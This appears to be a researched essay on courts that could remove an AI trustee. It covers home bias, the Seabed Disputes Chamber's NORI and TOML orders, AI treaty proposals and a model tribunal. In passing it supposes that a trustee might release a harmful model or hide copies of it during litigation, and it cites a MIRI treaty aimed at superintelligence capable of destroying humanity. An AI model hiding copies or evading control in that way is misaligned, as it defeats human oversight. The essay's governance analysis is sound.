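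A 10% increase would turn a 50% chance of winning into 55%. That might decide a close case, such as one about whether a trustee was careless to delay a medicine, but it should rarely save a trustee that had clearly refused an audit.

Bias can also affect whether a court hears a case. American judges may dismiss a lawsuit if a court in another country could hear it more conveniently. Whytock found no sign that judges favoured American parties when choosing which country's law to apply, but reported some evidence of bias in these dismissals. After the gas leak at Bhopal, for example, a judge in New York sent the Indian victims' claims against an American company back to India. Cases dismissed this way never reach judgment, so studies of win rates miss them.

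### Courts and the governments that pay them

Research on China helps to show where home bias comes from. Most of it concerns courts favouring companies from their own area over rivals from elsewhere in China. Long and Wang (2016), in *Judicial Local Protectionism In China*, studied intellectual property cases from five provinces and found that claimants were more likely to win if they were based where the court sat. Local governments had long controlled their courts' budgets and appointments, and they wanted local companies to do well.

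From 2014, China moved this control up to provincial governments at different times in different places, so researchers could compare courts that had changed with courts that had not. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration* that local defendants' success rate against outsiders fell by 7.3%, or about three percentage points. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of win rates, because the reform changed who controlled the courts without changing the law they applied. Outsiders may have brought weaker cases once they trusted the courts more, which would have raised local defendants' success rate, so the true effect may have been larger.

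SCCEI's *Assessing the Economic Impact of Judicial Centralization in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that the reform lowered the success rate of companies with ties to the local government by 15.8%, but did not lower it for those with ties to the provincial or central government. Moving control of a court to a higher level of government may therefore do little to reduce bias towards a company that the higher level also wants to protect. In any country, that would probably include a leading AI company.

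Zhang and Cao (2019), in *How Fair is Patent Litigation in China?*, examined Beijing judgments from 2004 to 2011 and found that foreign claimants won more often than Chinese ones, although damages were extremely low. Managing IP's *Chinese companies may not have home-court advantage* reports similar results for intellectual property cases since 2006. Foreign claimants won about 75% of their cases against Chinese defendants, while Chinese claimants won about 63%. These figures are close to those in the made-up example, so either a fair court or a biased one could have produced them.

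Courts may also award less to outsiders who win. Yang, Jiang and Wang studied 47,641 Chinese trademark judgments from 2014 to 2021 and found that claimants from outside the area won more often but received less compensation. A court could likewise find that an AI trustee had breached its duty but order only a small payment.

Officials can favour local inventors before any lawsuit begins. *Technology Protectionism and the Patent System* (2022) examined half a million inventions submitted to China's patent office. It found that in technologies the government considered strategic, foreigners were about 50% more likely than locals to be refused a patent. Officials made these decisions, not judges, but the results suggest that favouritism may be stronger in industries a government considers vital.

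### How international judges vote

An international court might not be fairer, because its judges come from countries too. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that ICJ judges voted in favour of the states that had appointed them. The judges also tended to favour states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found that judges favoured their own states in cases from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, examined votes up to January 2023 and found that when judges disagreed, they divided much as their home states did in the UN General Assembly.

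Case selection is less of a problem here than in national courts, because all the judges in a case hear the same arguments. The strength of the case therefore cannot explain why one judge votes differently from the rest. However, a judge who votes for their own country may not be trying to help its government, which may have nominated someone who already shared its view of the law.

Some judges do vote against their own country. In 1952 the British judge Arnold McNair agreed that the ICJ had no jurisdiction over Britain's claim against Iran, which had nationalised a British oil company.

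National loyalty also has less effect on a bench of fifteen than on a court with one judge. A state without a judge of its own can appoint one for a contentious case, so the two sides' national votes will often cancel out. But a single vote can still matter, as the casting vote did in the 1966 Namibia case.

### Orders that stop people suing abroad

A court can also help a home company by keeping its opponents out of other courts. Lewis Silkin's *WTO rules in favour of China in EU patent enforcement complaint* (2025) describes anti-suit injunctions, which are temporary orders that stop a party from starting or continuing a parallel case elsewhere. Several famous ones concern standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet an industry standard, such as 4G for phones.

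American judges barred companies from enforcing foreign court orders before Chinese judges did. In 2012 a court in Seattle barred Motorola from enforcing a German order against Microsoft. In 2018 a court in San Francisco barred Huawei, a Chinese company, from enforcing Chinese orders against Samsung, a South Korean one. Neither order shows that the court favoured its own country's companies, because Microsoft and Motorola were both American and neither of the main companies in the second case was.

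In August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court barred Conversant, a patent company registered in Luxembourg, from enforcing a German order against Huawei. National Law Review's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025) reports that the court allowed fines of one million yuan a day if Conversant disobeyed. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2022, citing this order and four others. Four of the five helped Chinese companies, but one helped Samsung against Sweden's Ericsson, so the judges may have been favouring phone makers over patent owners.

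A WTO panel report made public in April 2025 found that the orders reflected a policy that began with guidelines from the Supreme People's Court and had political support, according to EU Reporter's *EU appeals panel report in WTO dispute with China on anti-suit injunctions* (2025). The panel did not accept that the policy violated the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, but arbitrators reversed that conclusion on 21 July 2025. They held that WTO members must not frustrate the systems by which other members protect intellectual property, as IPPT's *WTO Arbitration* (2026) explains.

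The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy* reports that China later told the WTO it had withdrawn the injunction policy. The dispute was about this policy, not whether individual judges were prejudiced. A judge who followed the Supreme People's Court was applying a rule that suited Chinese industry rather than bending a neutral one.

South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the award imposes cross-border duties that the agreement does not contain and threatens the autonomy of national courts. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* reports that in March 2026 the WTO set up a panel to consider a second EU complaint, about Chinese decisions that fix worldwide royalties, even for patents granted outside China. Britain's Supreme Court also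 upheld a decision in 2020 that set worldwide terms for Huawei.

A court in an AI trustee's home state could use the same tactic. Suppose a Kenyan hospital group sued OpenAI in Nairobi over access to a medical model. If the group also had property in California, a judge there might order it to drop the case and fine it if it refused. The WTO award would probably not help the group, because it concerns intellectual property and only governments can bring WTO complaints.

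### Recent decisions on AI companies

*Musk v. Altman* cannot test home bias because the main parties were both American. Other recent AI cases involved parties from different countries. In November 2025 an English court rejected most of the claims that Getty Images, an American photo agency, had brought against Stability AI, a London company. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case that a German music rights society had brought over song lyrics.

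The domestic party did well in both cases, but it lost in a third. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled largely for Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, in a copyright dispute with the American AI start-up Ross Intelligence. All three judges gave legal reasons that might have persuaded a judge from any country, so the cases cannot show how nationality affected the results.

Some rulings protect AI developers in general. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that in March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court issued the first legally effective Chinese judgment protecting an AI model's structure and parameters. That protection could help foreign developers as much as Chinese ones if courts apply it evenly.

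In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked measures that the Trump administration had taken against Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its AI models. The ruling is good evidence that American judges can resist their government, but because it helped an American company, it does not show what the judge would have done for a foreign one.

### Whether home bias disqualifies a home court

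Someone who distrusts the home state's courts could argue as follows:

1. A court should not decide a dispute if people have good reason to fear that it will favour one side.
2. Courts tend to favour their own country's companies over foreigners with equally strong cases.
3. This tendency would be at least as strong for an AI trustee, because its home state would have so much to lose.
4. Most beneficiaries live outside any one home state, so the bias would harm most of the people the trustee is supposed to serve.
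5. So the home state's courts should not decide whether to remove the trustee.

American law requires federal judges to withdraw from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". But judges do not withdraw just because they share a party's nationality. If they had to, no national court could hear a dispute between a citizen and a foreigner.

The evidence that courts favour home companies is moderately strong for American patent cases and weak for most other cases. Nobody has measured what happens when a company is as important as an AI trustee would be. The Chinese research suggests that political ties matter, and governments would have strong reasons to protect such a trustee. But the case would also attract worldwide attention, which might make a judge more careful.

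The parties in a removal case need not divide by nationality, even though most beneficiaries would be foreigners wherever the court sat. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and even India has less than a fifth. Delaware's attorney general could sue the OpenAI Foundation, and many Americans might want its directors removed. Both sides would then be American, so the kind of bias that researchers have measured would not arise.

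The court's choice of a successor could still harm foreigners. A judge might remove directors who had sold their own drug company cheap access to the AI, then appoint honest Americans who put American hospitals first. Home bias may therefore be a greater danger when a court appoints a new trustee than when it removes the old one.

Nandkumar and colleagues found home bias among American federal judges and attribute it to the judges' own sympathies. Defenders of the home court can point out that these judges serve for life, so the government cannot punish them for a ruling by refusing to reappoint them. Life tenure protects judges from such pressure but does not remove their sympathies.

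Appeals allow more judges to check the decision, though those judges usually come from the same country. Appeals can also be expensive. The Mississippi courts required Loewen to post a $625 million bond before it could appeal, and it settled instead. A rich AI trustee could afford to appeal, but a small charity suing it might not.

Published reasons are a better safeguard. If a judge allowed a trustee to refuse inspectors, lawyers in every country could compare the ruling with the words of the trust. The nationalistic language that Nandkumar and colleagues found shows that written reasons can reveal bias even when they do not prevent it.

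The best reply to the concern about national bias is that no other court has equal power. A foreign judge cannot replace a Delaware corporation's directors, and might also want the technology for a company at home. American law has a "rule of necessity" that lets a judge with an interest in a case decide it when no other judge could. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over laws that had blocked their pay rises and every federal judge had a financial interest in the result.

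Home bias would also usually work in the trustee's favour. A biased home court might leave a bad trustee in place, but the trustee would also stay if no court could remove it. Foreigners would have little reason to suspect favouritism if the court removed the trustee, except in the choice of a successor, but more reason if it refused. The founders could therefore keep the home court's power to remove the trustee, and let a more neutral tribunal review any refusal and choose the successor.

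## The seabed tribunal that private companies can use

A neutral international tribunal already exists for the deep seabed, which is held on behalf of humankind. The Seabed Disputes Chamber consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which sits in Hamburg. Unlike the ICJ, it can hear claims by and against private companies and give binding judgments against an international organisation. Nobody used these powers until 2026, when two mining companies sued the organisation that manages the seabed.

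### Minerals held for everyone

Potato-sized rocks called polymetallic nodules lie on the floor of the deep Pacific. They contain metals such as nickel, cobalt and copper, which are used in batteries and military equipment. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that no country should own the deep seabed and that its wealth should benefit everyone. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) turned this idea into law by making the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the "common heritage of mankind" ("humankind" in newer documents). The Convention came into force in 1994 and has 172 parties, according to United Nations records.

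No state may claim sovereignty over this part of the seabed, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts. The parties to the Convention agreed never to amend the basic principle of common heritage and not to join any agreement that departs from it.

The Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, is the closest existing equivalent of a trustee for humanity, though it manages minerals rather than AI. Every party to the Convention is a member. A Council of thirty-six member states makes most decisions about mining, on the advice of an expert Legal and Technical Commission.

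So far the Authority has done no mining itself. It signs contracts that give a company or a state body the exclusive right to explore one area for fifteen years. In early 2026 it had twenty-one contractors, but none could yet extract minerals for sale because the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining.

A private contractor needs a sponsoring state, which must be a party to the Convention and supervise the company. In 2011 the Chamber advised that sponsors have a duty of due diligence, much like the one in the ICJ's later climate opinion. It also advised that poor states generally have to meet the same standard as rich ones, since companies might otherwise set up wherever supervision was weakest.

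### How a company gets into court

Article 187 of the Convention sets out the disputes that the Chamber can hear. The main ones are:

- disputes between member states about the seabed rules
- disputes between a member state and the Authority
- disputes between the parties to a seabed contract, including companies, about the contract itself or about conduct that harms the other party's legitimate interests
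- disputes between the Authority and a sponsored company that has applied for a contract.

A company can take part in cases at the Chamber because its sponsoring state accepted the Chamber's jurisdiction by joining the Convention, and the company accepted the seabed rules by signing a contract with the Authority. The Authority would normally be immune from lawsuits in national courts, but the Convention allows contractors to sue it at the Chamber. The Authority can also sue a contractor that breaks the rules.

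This avoids several difficulties claimants face at the ICJ. Nobody has to agree to a case after a dispute has begun. The Convention bans reservations unless one of its articles expressly permits them, so a state cannot join but reject the Chamber, as the United Arab Emirates did with the ICJ's role under the Genocide Convention. Member states must also enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court. No comparable rule applied in *Medellín*, so Texas could ignore the ICJ.

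But most people have no access to the Chamber. A Tongan fisherman or an environmental charity has no seabed contract, so neither can sue. In the proceedings for the 2011 opinion, the judges refused to let Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature take part even as outside advisers. Rozas Porras (2026), in *Can a Private Company Litigate the Common Heritage of Mankind?*, observes that humankind has "no seat in the courtroom", although it is the ultimate beneficiary.

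Member states could sue on humankind's behalf, though none has tried. The Chamber suggested in 2011 that any of them might be entitled to claim compensation for damage to the seabed environment, because the duty to protect it is *erga omnes* (owed to all).

### How a contractor can lose its rights

The Convention's rules on removing a contractor are in Article 18 of its third annex. The Authority may suspend or terminate a contractor's rights in only two situations:

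- Despite warnings, the contractor has committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the fundamental terms of its contract, the Convention's seabed provisions and the Authority's rules.
- The contractor has failed to obey a final, binding decision in a dispute.

The Authority's standard contract also allows termination for insolvency. For less serious violations, the Authority can impose a fine. The test for termination is harder to meet than the Uniform Trust Code's test for removing a trustee, so a seabed contractor that was merely careless would probably keep its contract.

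The Authority also cannot enforce a fine, suspension or termination until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its judicial remedies. Under the standard contract, a termination takes effect sixty days after the Authority gives notice. If the contractor disputes it within that time, the contract stays in force unless judges or arbitrators end it with a final, binding decision. The Council can still issue an emergency order halting operations at once to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

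Article 189 limits what the judges can do in such a case. They may not rule on how the Authority uses its discretionary powers, replace its discretion with their own, or declare its regulations invalid. They may decide whether the Authority broke the contract or the Convention when it applied its rules to a particular company, decide whether it exceeded or misused its powers, and award damages. If the Authority terminated a contract, the judges could presumably check whether it had given warnings and whether the violations had been wilful. They could not overturn the decision just because they would have preferred a fine.

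The Authority can also let a contract expire. Contractors may apply for extensions of up to five years, and a company that does not get one loses its exclusive rights without any finding of serious wrongdoing.

The Convention has a different procedure for a member state that grossly and persistently violates the seabed rules. The Assembly, a political body in which all members sit, can suspend the state's membership rights on the Council's recommendation, but only after the Chamber's judges have found that the violations occurred.

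A contractor is more like a tenant than a trustee. The Authority is the body that acts for humankind, and nobody can ask the Chamber to remove it. It would remain in place even if it lost every case, and only the member states could replace it, by changing the treaty.

### The inquiry into two sister companies

The companies that sued in 2026 were Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Both are wholly owned subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Nauru, which now also uses the name Naoero, sponsors NORI, and Tonga sponsors TOML. NORI signed its exploration contract in July 2011 and TOML in January 2012. Both contracts cover areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

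In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. Shortly afterwards, The Metals Company announced that it would pursue commercial mining through an American subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* (2026) reports that observers saw this as an attempt to sidestep the Authority.

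The American subsidiary's own paperwork supports that view. In its written response to the lawsuits, the International Seabed Authority (2026) quoted an application from July 2025 in which the subsidiary acknowledged that the area it wanted overlapped with areas under contract to NORI and TOML. The application also quoted a new sponsorship agreement between NORI and Nauru, the state responsible for supervising it. Nauru had promised not to oppose or obstruct the group's American applications, or any mining under an American permit, except to defend its own rights or reputation.

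On 21 July 2025 the Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaking their obligations and told the Commission to pay particular attention to activity outside the Convention. All twenty-one contractors replied that nothing had put them at risk. NORI and TOML added that the Council's decision was unlawful.

The Commission was not satisfied, and on 16 March 2026 both companies received three questions:

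- Had they done, or did they plan to do, anything that might help someone appropriate part of the seabed outside the Convention?
- Had they acted, or did they plan to act, inconsistently with their exclusive rights under their contracts?
- Had such activities included sharing exploration data with outsiders, or would they in future?

NORI had until 31 May to answer the Commission's questions. On 21 April it asked what procedure the Commission was following and on what legal basis it was asking the questions. The Commission's chair replied on 13 May that she could not answer without the other members, who were not in session. They were not due to meet again until 29 June, so NORI had to respond before the Commission could explain the procedure or the legal basis.

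NORI had another reason to worry, because its contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026 and the Commission was about to consider its application for a five-year extension. Instead of answering the questions, NORI and TOML submitted applications to the Chamber. The applications were dated 30 May and reached the court's registry on 5 June.

### What the judges ordered

NORI and TOML complained that the Authority had singled them out without notice or a fair chance to respond. They did not ask the judges to decide whether they had broken their contracts. The companies wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry, and to stop the Authority from publishing or relying on its findings, until they could decide the case. NORI also wanted to stop the inquiry from damaging its chances of an extension. The Authority replied that it had only asked questions, and that Article 189 protected its discretion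 to choose which ones.

The lawsuit almost worked against NORI. On 29 June the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid any step that might undermine a later order. The Authority interpreted this request broadly, and its Commission was advised to stop considering NORI's application for an extension. NORI, with three weeks left on its contract, then had to explain that it still wanted the application to go ahead. The Commission resumed work on it in July.

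On 18 July, in *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. v. International Seabed Authority* (2026), the ITLOS judges unanimously ordered three provisional measures. The Authority had to follow the applicable law, including due process, in the inquiry and the extension procedure. It had to explain the inquiry's procedures and questions so that NORI could respond meaningfully within a reasonable time. Both sides had to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse. The judges issued a nearly identical order the same day in *Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. v. International Seabed Authority* (2026). That order didn't cover an extension because TOML's contract ran until January 2027.

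The judges did not suspend the inquiry or stop the Authority from publishing its findings. They also denied the Authority's request to make the companies pay its costs. Both sides had to report by 31 August on how they had carried out the measures.

The most important part of the order concerns Article 189. The judges accepted that it barred them from deciding whether the Authority had been right to investigate, or whether the Authority should extend a contract. But they held that due process is "extraneous" to the Authority's discretion, because the law requires the Authority to respect it whatever it decides. They relied heavily on the Authority's own documents, and enforced the Council's March 2026 instruction that the Commission ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage".

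At the hearing, the Authority's lawyers had promised to treat the companies fairly. The judges thought the promise helped but was too general, since nobody had answered NORI's request for clarification. They also reasoned that money could not always make up for an unfair procedure, because a company cannot easily regain a lost chance to influence a decision.

Rozas Porras calls the line between discretion and due process elegant but doubts that it will hold, because each new procedural right reduces the regulator's discretion. For example, a contractor that could demand to see all the evidence before answering any question would largely control the inquiry. The judges stopped well short of granting such a right, and their ruling on jurisdiction was provisional, so they could still change it when they decide the full case.

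Critics question the companies' motives. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the litigation a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the American applications. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, thinks the companies were both defending real rights and seeking leverage. This seems right, because a unanimous court found their complaint plausible, but by 25 June the companies had still not given the Authority a substantive answer to its three questions.

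Soon after the order, the Council extended NORI's contract by five years from 22 July. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council also postponed its rules for commercial mining. The Authority had to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, which had not found any violation. It therefore renewed NORI's exclusive rights while still investigating whether NORI was helping a related company get around the treaty. The Authority could still terminate the contract, but only if it met the much stricter test in Article 18. No further ruling in either case had appeared by early December 2026.

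The inquiry may depend on whether NORI and TOML are responsible for what their sister company does. Companies in the same group are normally legally separate. The standard contract covers the contractor's employees, subcontractors and agents, and forbids the contractor to take part "directly or indirectly" in prohibited transactions, but it does not mention sister companies. To terminate NORI's contract, the Authority would probably have to show that NORI itself had helped its sister company, perhaps by handing over its exploration data. In a declaration attached to the order, Judge Kittichaisaree raised the possibility that the Chamber might eventually treat such an arrangement as an evasion of treaty obligations.

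### Mining outside the treaty

The United States has never ratified the Convention. Other governments revised its seabed rules in 1994, partly to meet American objections, and reserved a Council seat for the United States if it joined, but the Senate has not approved the Convention. In 1980, Congress passed a law on seabed mining as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect, and American companies can still apply for permits under that law.

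The Chamber has no power over the US government, which has not joined the Convention, or over The Metals Company's American subsidiary, which has no contract with the Authority and no sponsor. The Authority can put pressure on NORI and TOML and ask its members for help. The Convention forbids members to recognise rights over seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, so they could refuse to let anyone sell or process the minerals on their territory. Similar isolation did not quickly force South Africa out of Namibia, and it would do little to stop a company that could sell everything in the United States.

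The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American permitting agency, has certified one of the subsidiary's exploration applications, an early step towards a licence. The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision by mid-December on an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision had appeared by early December.

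Two conservation groups challenged the certification in an American court on 30 September. According to a press release from one of them, Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they accuse NOAA of withholding documents the public should have been able to review, including studies of the environmental effects and information on whether the company qualifies for a licence.

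The groups may have standing for the same reason the voters in *FEC v. Akins* did, if the 1980 law entitled the public to this information. But their case is about American procedure, not the common heritage of humankind. If they won, NOAA might have to publish the documents and reconsider the application, which it could then approve.

International law may still limit what the United States can allow. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law requires even states outside the Convention to prevent pollution from seabed mining and to assess its environmental effects beforehand. These duties do not depend on who may take the minerals. The Authority's Council could ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on these duties without American consent, though the opinion would be no more binding than the one on Namibia.

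### What would carry over to AI

No treaty gives AI a status like that of the deep seabed, and one would be harder to create than the Convention was. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially during the Convention's negotiation, so governments were mostly giving up future opportunities. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already own their models and have investors who expect a return. Even without that difficulty, the Convention took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to come into force.

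The use of contracts could be easier to apply to AI. In test case A, an international AI authority could offer a company something it wanted, such as access to member states' markets. In return, the company would sign a contract that let an international tribunal hear claims against it.

The contract would have to bind the company that holds the model. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, an American developer might sign through a subsidiary in a small member state, as The Metals Company did through NORI. The tribunal could then end the subsidiary's contract, but the parent would keep the model and could work through another subsidiary.

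Ending a contract would also achieve less against an AI company than against a seabed contractor. The Chamber noted that a seabed contractor acquires no independent title to the resources. If NORI lost its contract, the nodules would still be on the ocean floor, and anyone who wanted to take them would need large ships that other countries could see. An AI company that lost its contract would still have the model weights, unless the contract had put them under the authority's control from the start.

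Letting contractors stay in place while they litigate makes sense for exploration, which takes decades and causes limited damage in any one year. It would be dangerous for AI, because a trustee could release a harmful model or hide copies of it while the case continued. The emergency order suits AI better, since the Authority can stop the work first and defend its decision in court afterwards. Judges can also move quickly when they have to, as the Chamber did when it ruled on NORI's request six weeks after receiving it.

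A treaty like the Convention would help in test case B only if the government running the AI project joined. Other members could then sue it without asking for its consent. But the Convention's penalty for gross violations is the loss of membership rights, and a government could lose those and still keep its AI. A major power could also stay out of the treaty, as the United States has stayed out of the Convention, or leave later.

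The seabed system fits test case C best, because the AI organisation would have the Authority's role and have to answer claims in court. A rule like Article 189 would let judges intervene if the organisation refused an audit that the treaty required, and probably also if it misused its power by giving its own drug company cheap access to the model. They could not interfere with an honest decision to delay a medicine. Even after serious misconduct, they could not replace the organisation, because the Convention gives the Chamber no such power over the Authority.

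A patient harmed by the organisation could not sue it either, and would have to persuade a member state to bring the case. The patient's own government might refuse if it profited from the technology or had promised not to object, as Nauru did.

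## What a tribunal for an AI trustee would need

A tribunal for an AI trustee would need the power to replace the trustee, a power the Seabed Disputes Chamber does not have over the International Seabed Authority. Several plans for governing AI include a way to settle disputes, and a few courts already decide whether people may keep their positions.

### How AI proposals deal with disputes

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest AI training runs. The aim is to delay artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

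Under Article XI of the draft, a government that suspects another member of a violation notifies that member. The accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining government can turn to an Executive Council. The Council can require extra monitoring, make a member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

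The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as acting by unanimous consensus. Either government could therefore block a finding against itself or against a company it wanted to protect. The draft gives no court a role, although Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention, their model for this article, encourages members to refer cases to the ICJ. The draft does include one power of removal, over the head of the treaty's technical body, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall early if both governments agree.

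Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes limits that would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. A government could leave sooner in extraordinary circumstances, but Finke proposes no court, so nobody would rule on whether the circumstances qualified. The same gap caused a dispute in 2003, when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and many other members refused to recognise its withdrawal.

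A plan from China would let many more people bring a case. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for binding mediation and arbitration open to governments, companies, researchers and the public. It cites the WTO's dispute system as a model, but only governments can bring WTO complaints, so the model does not fit the aim of broad access. The plan does not describe the judges or give them power to remove anyone.

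Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, come closer to proposing a standing AI court. They want AI systems to respect people's rights not to be harmed, such as the right to life. Specialised courts, perhaps including a new European one, would hear cases against AI companies, and an international agency with its own adjudicators would settle disputes between states. These judges would decide whether an AI system had violated someone's rights, but not who should control it.

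*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) would send complaints about states to the UN Security Council or a new commission, and require each state to punish companies under its own law. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto action there. The paper mentions arbitration between companies and states but leaves it for others to develop.

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a court inside the AI company. Five to seven full-time employees would interpret the document that sets out how a model should behave, and the company would train later models on their rulings. This might improve the model, but the judges could hardly remove the directors who employed them. Darmon and Reed also think Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, has largely failed, citing its part-time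 members, the fewer than 250 cases it decided in five years, and Meta's power to reject its recommendations.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Could it reach a company? | Could it remove anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Through its government | Yes, the head of the technical body |
| Finke | Nobody named | Through its government | No |
| World Internet Conference | Mediators and arbitrators | Yes | No such power described |
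| Bajgar and Horenovsky | Specialised courts and an agency | Yes, mainly in national courts | No |
| Llerena | The Security Council or a commission | Through national law | No |
| Darmon and Reed | The company's own staff | Yes, on model behaviour only | No |

A claimant in test case A could use the public channel in the World Internet Conference's plan or the specialised courts in Bajgar and Horenovsky's plan, but replacing the trustee would still require a different set of rules.

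### Courts that decide who keeps an office

The European Union's Court of Justice can already remove a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, under Article 247 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The commissioner must be guilty of serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions for the job, and only the Commission or the member governments can ask the Court to act. Dismissing the whole Commission requires a two-thirds vote in the European Parliament instead.

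The Court has been cautious about punishing commissioners. Édith Cresson, a French commissioner, gave a dentist she knew a job as a scientific adviser. In 2006, years after she left office, the Court found that she had breached her duties but let her keep her full pension.

The Court also reviews removals by national governments. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It released him but barred him from doing his job. EU law protects central bank governors from political pressure, because those from euro countries help to set interest rates for the whole currency area. A government may dismiss a governor only if he or she has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job, and the governor or the European Central Bank can challenge the dismissal at the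 Court of Justice.

Latvia argued that it had only suspended Rimšēvičs as part of a criminal investigation. In *Rimšēvičs and ECB v Latvia* (2019), the Court treated the suspension as a removal, since governments could otherwise avoid the rule by suspending central bank governors they disliked. It then found that Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct, and annulled the ban directly instead of telling Latvia to lift it. Rimšēvičs went back to work, but in 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery, and he said he would appeal. The 2019 ruling had decided only whether Latvia had supported its accusation, not whether he was innocent.

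Such a tribunal could be based on a contract instead of a treaty. In arbitration, the parties agree by contract to let private judges settle a dispute. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, in Switzerland, has power over athletes and officials because they accept their sport's rules. Sepp Blatter is a former president of FIFA, the private association that governs football worldwide. No treaty gave the court authority over him, but in December 2016 it upheld his six-year ban from the sport.

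Arbitration agreements can be unfair to people who have no real choice about signing. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had been compelled to accept arbitration in order to compete. The court found that the arbitrators therefore owed her a fair trial and had violated her rights by refusing her a public hearing. An AI trustee would usually be freer to refuse the role than Pechstein was to give up her sport, but beneficiaries who never signed anything would have a strong claim to open hearings.

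The nearest private model for an AI trustee is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain name system. Its bylaws let people harmed by a breach of its rules bring a claim before an independent panel of arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. A separate body representing internet businesses, users, governments and technical groups can remove ICANN's directors, including the whole board at once. The panel does not control these removals, so a tribunal for an AI trustee would need to combine the powers of both bodies.

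### A model tribunal

**Consent.** The trustee's founding document and a treaty would both have to accept the tribunal, because neither would be enough alone. In test case A, the OpenAI Foundation would amend its certificate of incorporation to create a special member, a legal body whose only power would be to remove and appoint the foundation's directors when the tribunal ordered it. The foundation could not change this rule without the tribunal's approval. The treaty would stop the United States from forbidding the foundation to comply, and would ban reservations. In test case C, the organisation's founding treaty could serve as both the founding document and the treaty.

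**Claimants.** The trust's guardian would file first, with a permission stage for everyone else. Any state in the treaty could also file.

**Grounds.** The tribunal could remove a trustee that had:

- refused a required audit or given the inspectors false information
- used the AI to enrich itself or its directors
- lost control of a model and failed to regain it or limit the damage
- seriously or repeatedly broken another specific term of the trust
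- disobeyed the tribunal.

An honest decision to delay a medicine would not be on the list, even if it turned out badly.

**Standard of review.** The judges would establish the facts for themselves but leave the trustee's reasonable decisions alone. ICANN's arbitrators likewise examine a dispute afresh but may not replace the board's reasonable judgment with their own. Removal would require clear and convincing evidence, an American standard stricter than the one for most civil claims. The judges would also have to find that no milder order would protect the beneficiaries.

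The tribunal would have fifteen full-time judges, each serving a single nine-year term, so none would need to please anyone to be reappointed. A committee of senior judges from different countries would appoint them. Five judges, drawn by lot, would hear each case, with no more than one from the trustee's home state. Judges could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving the tribunal.

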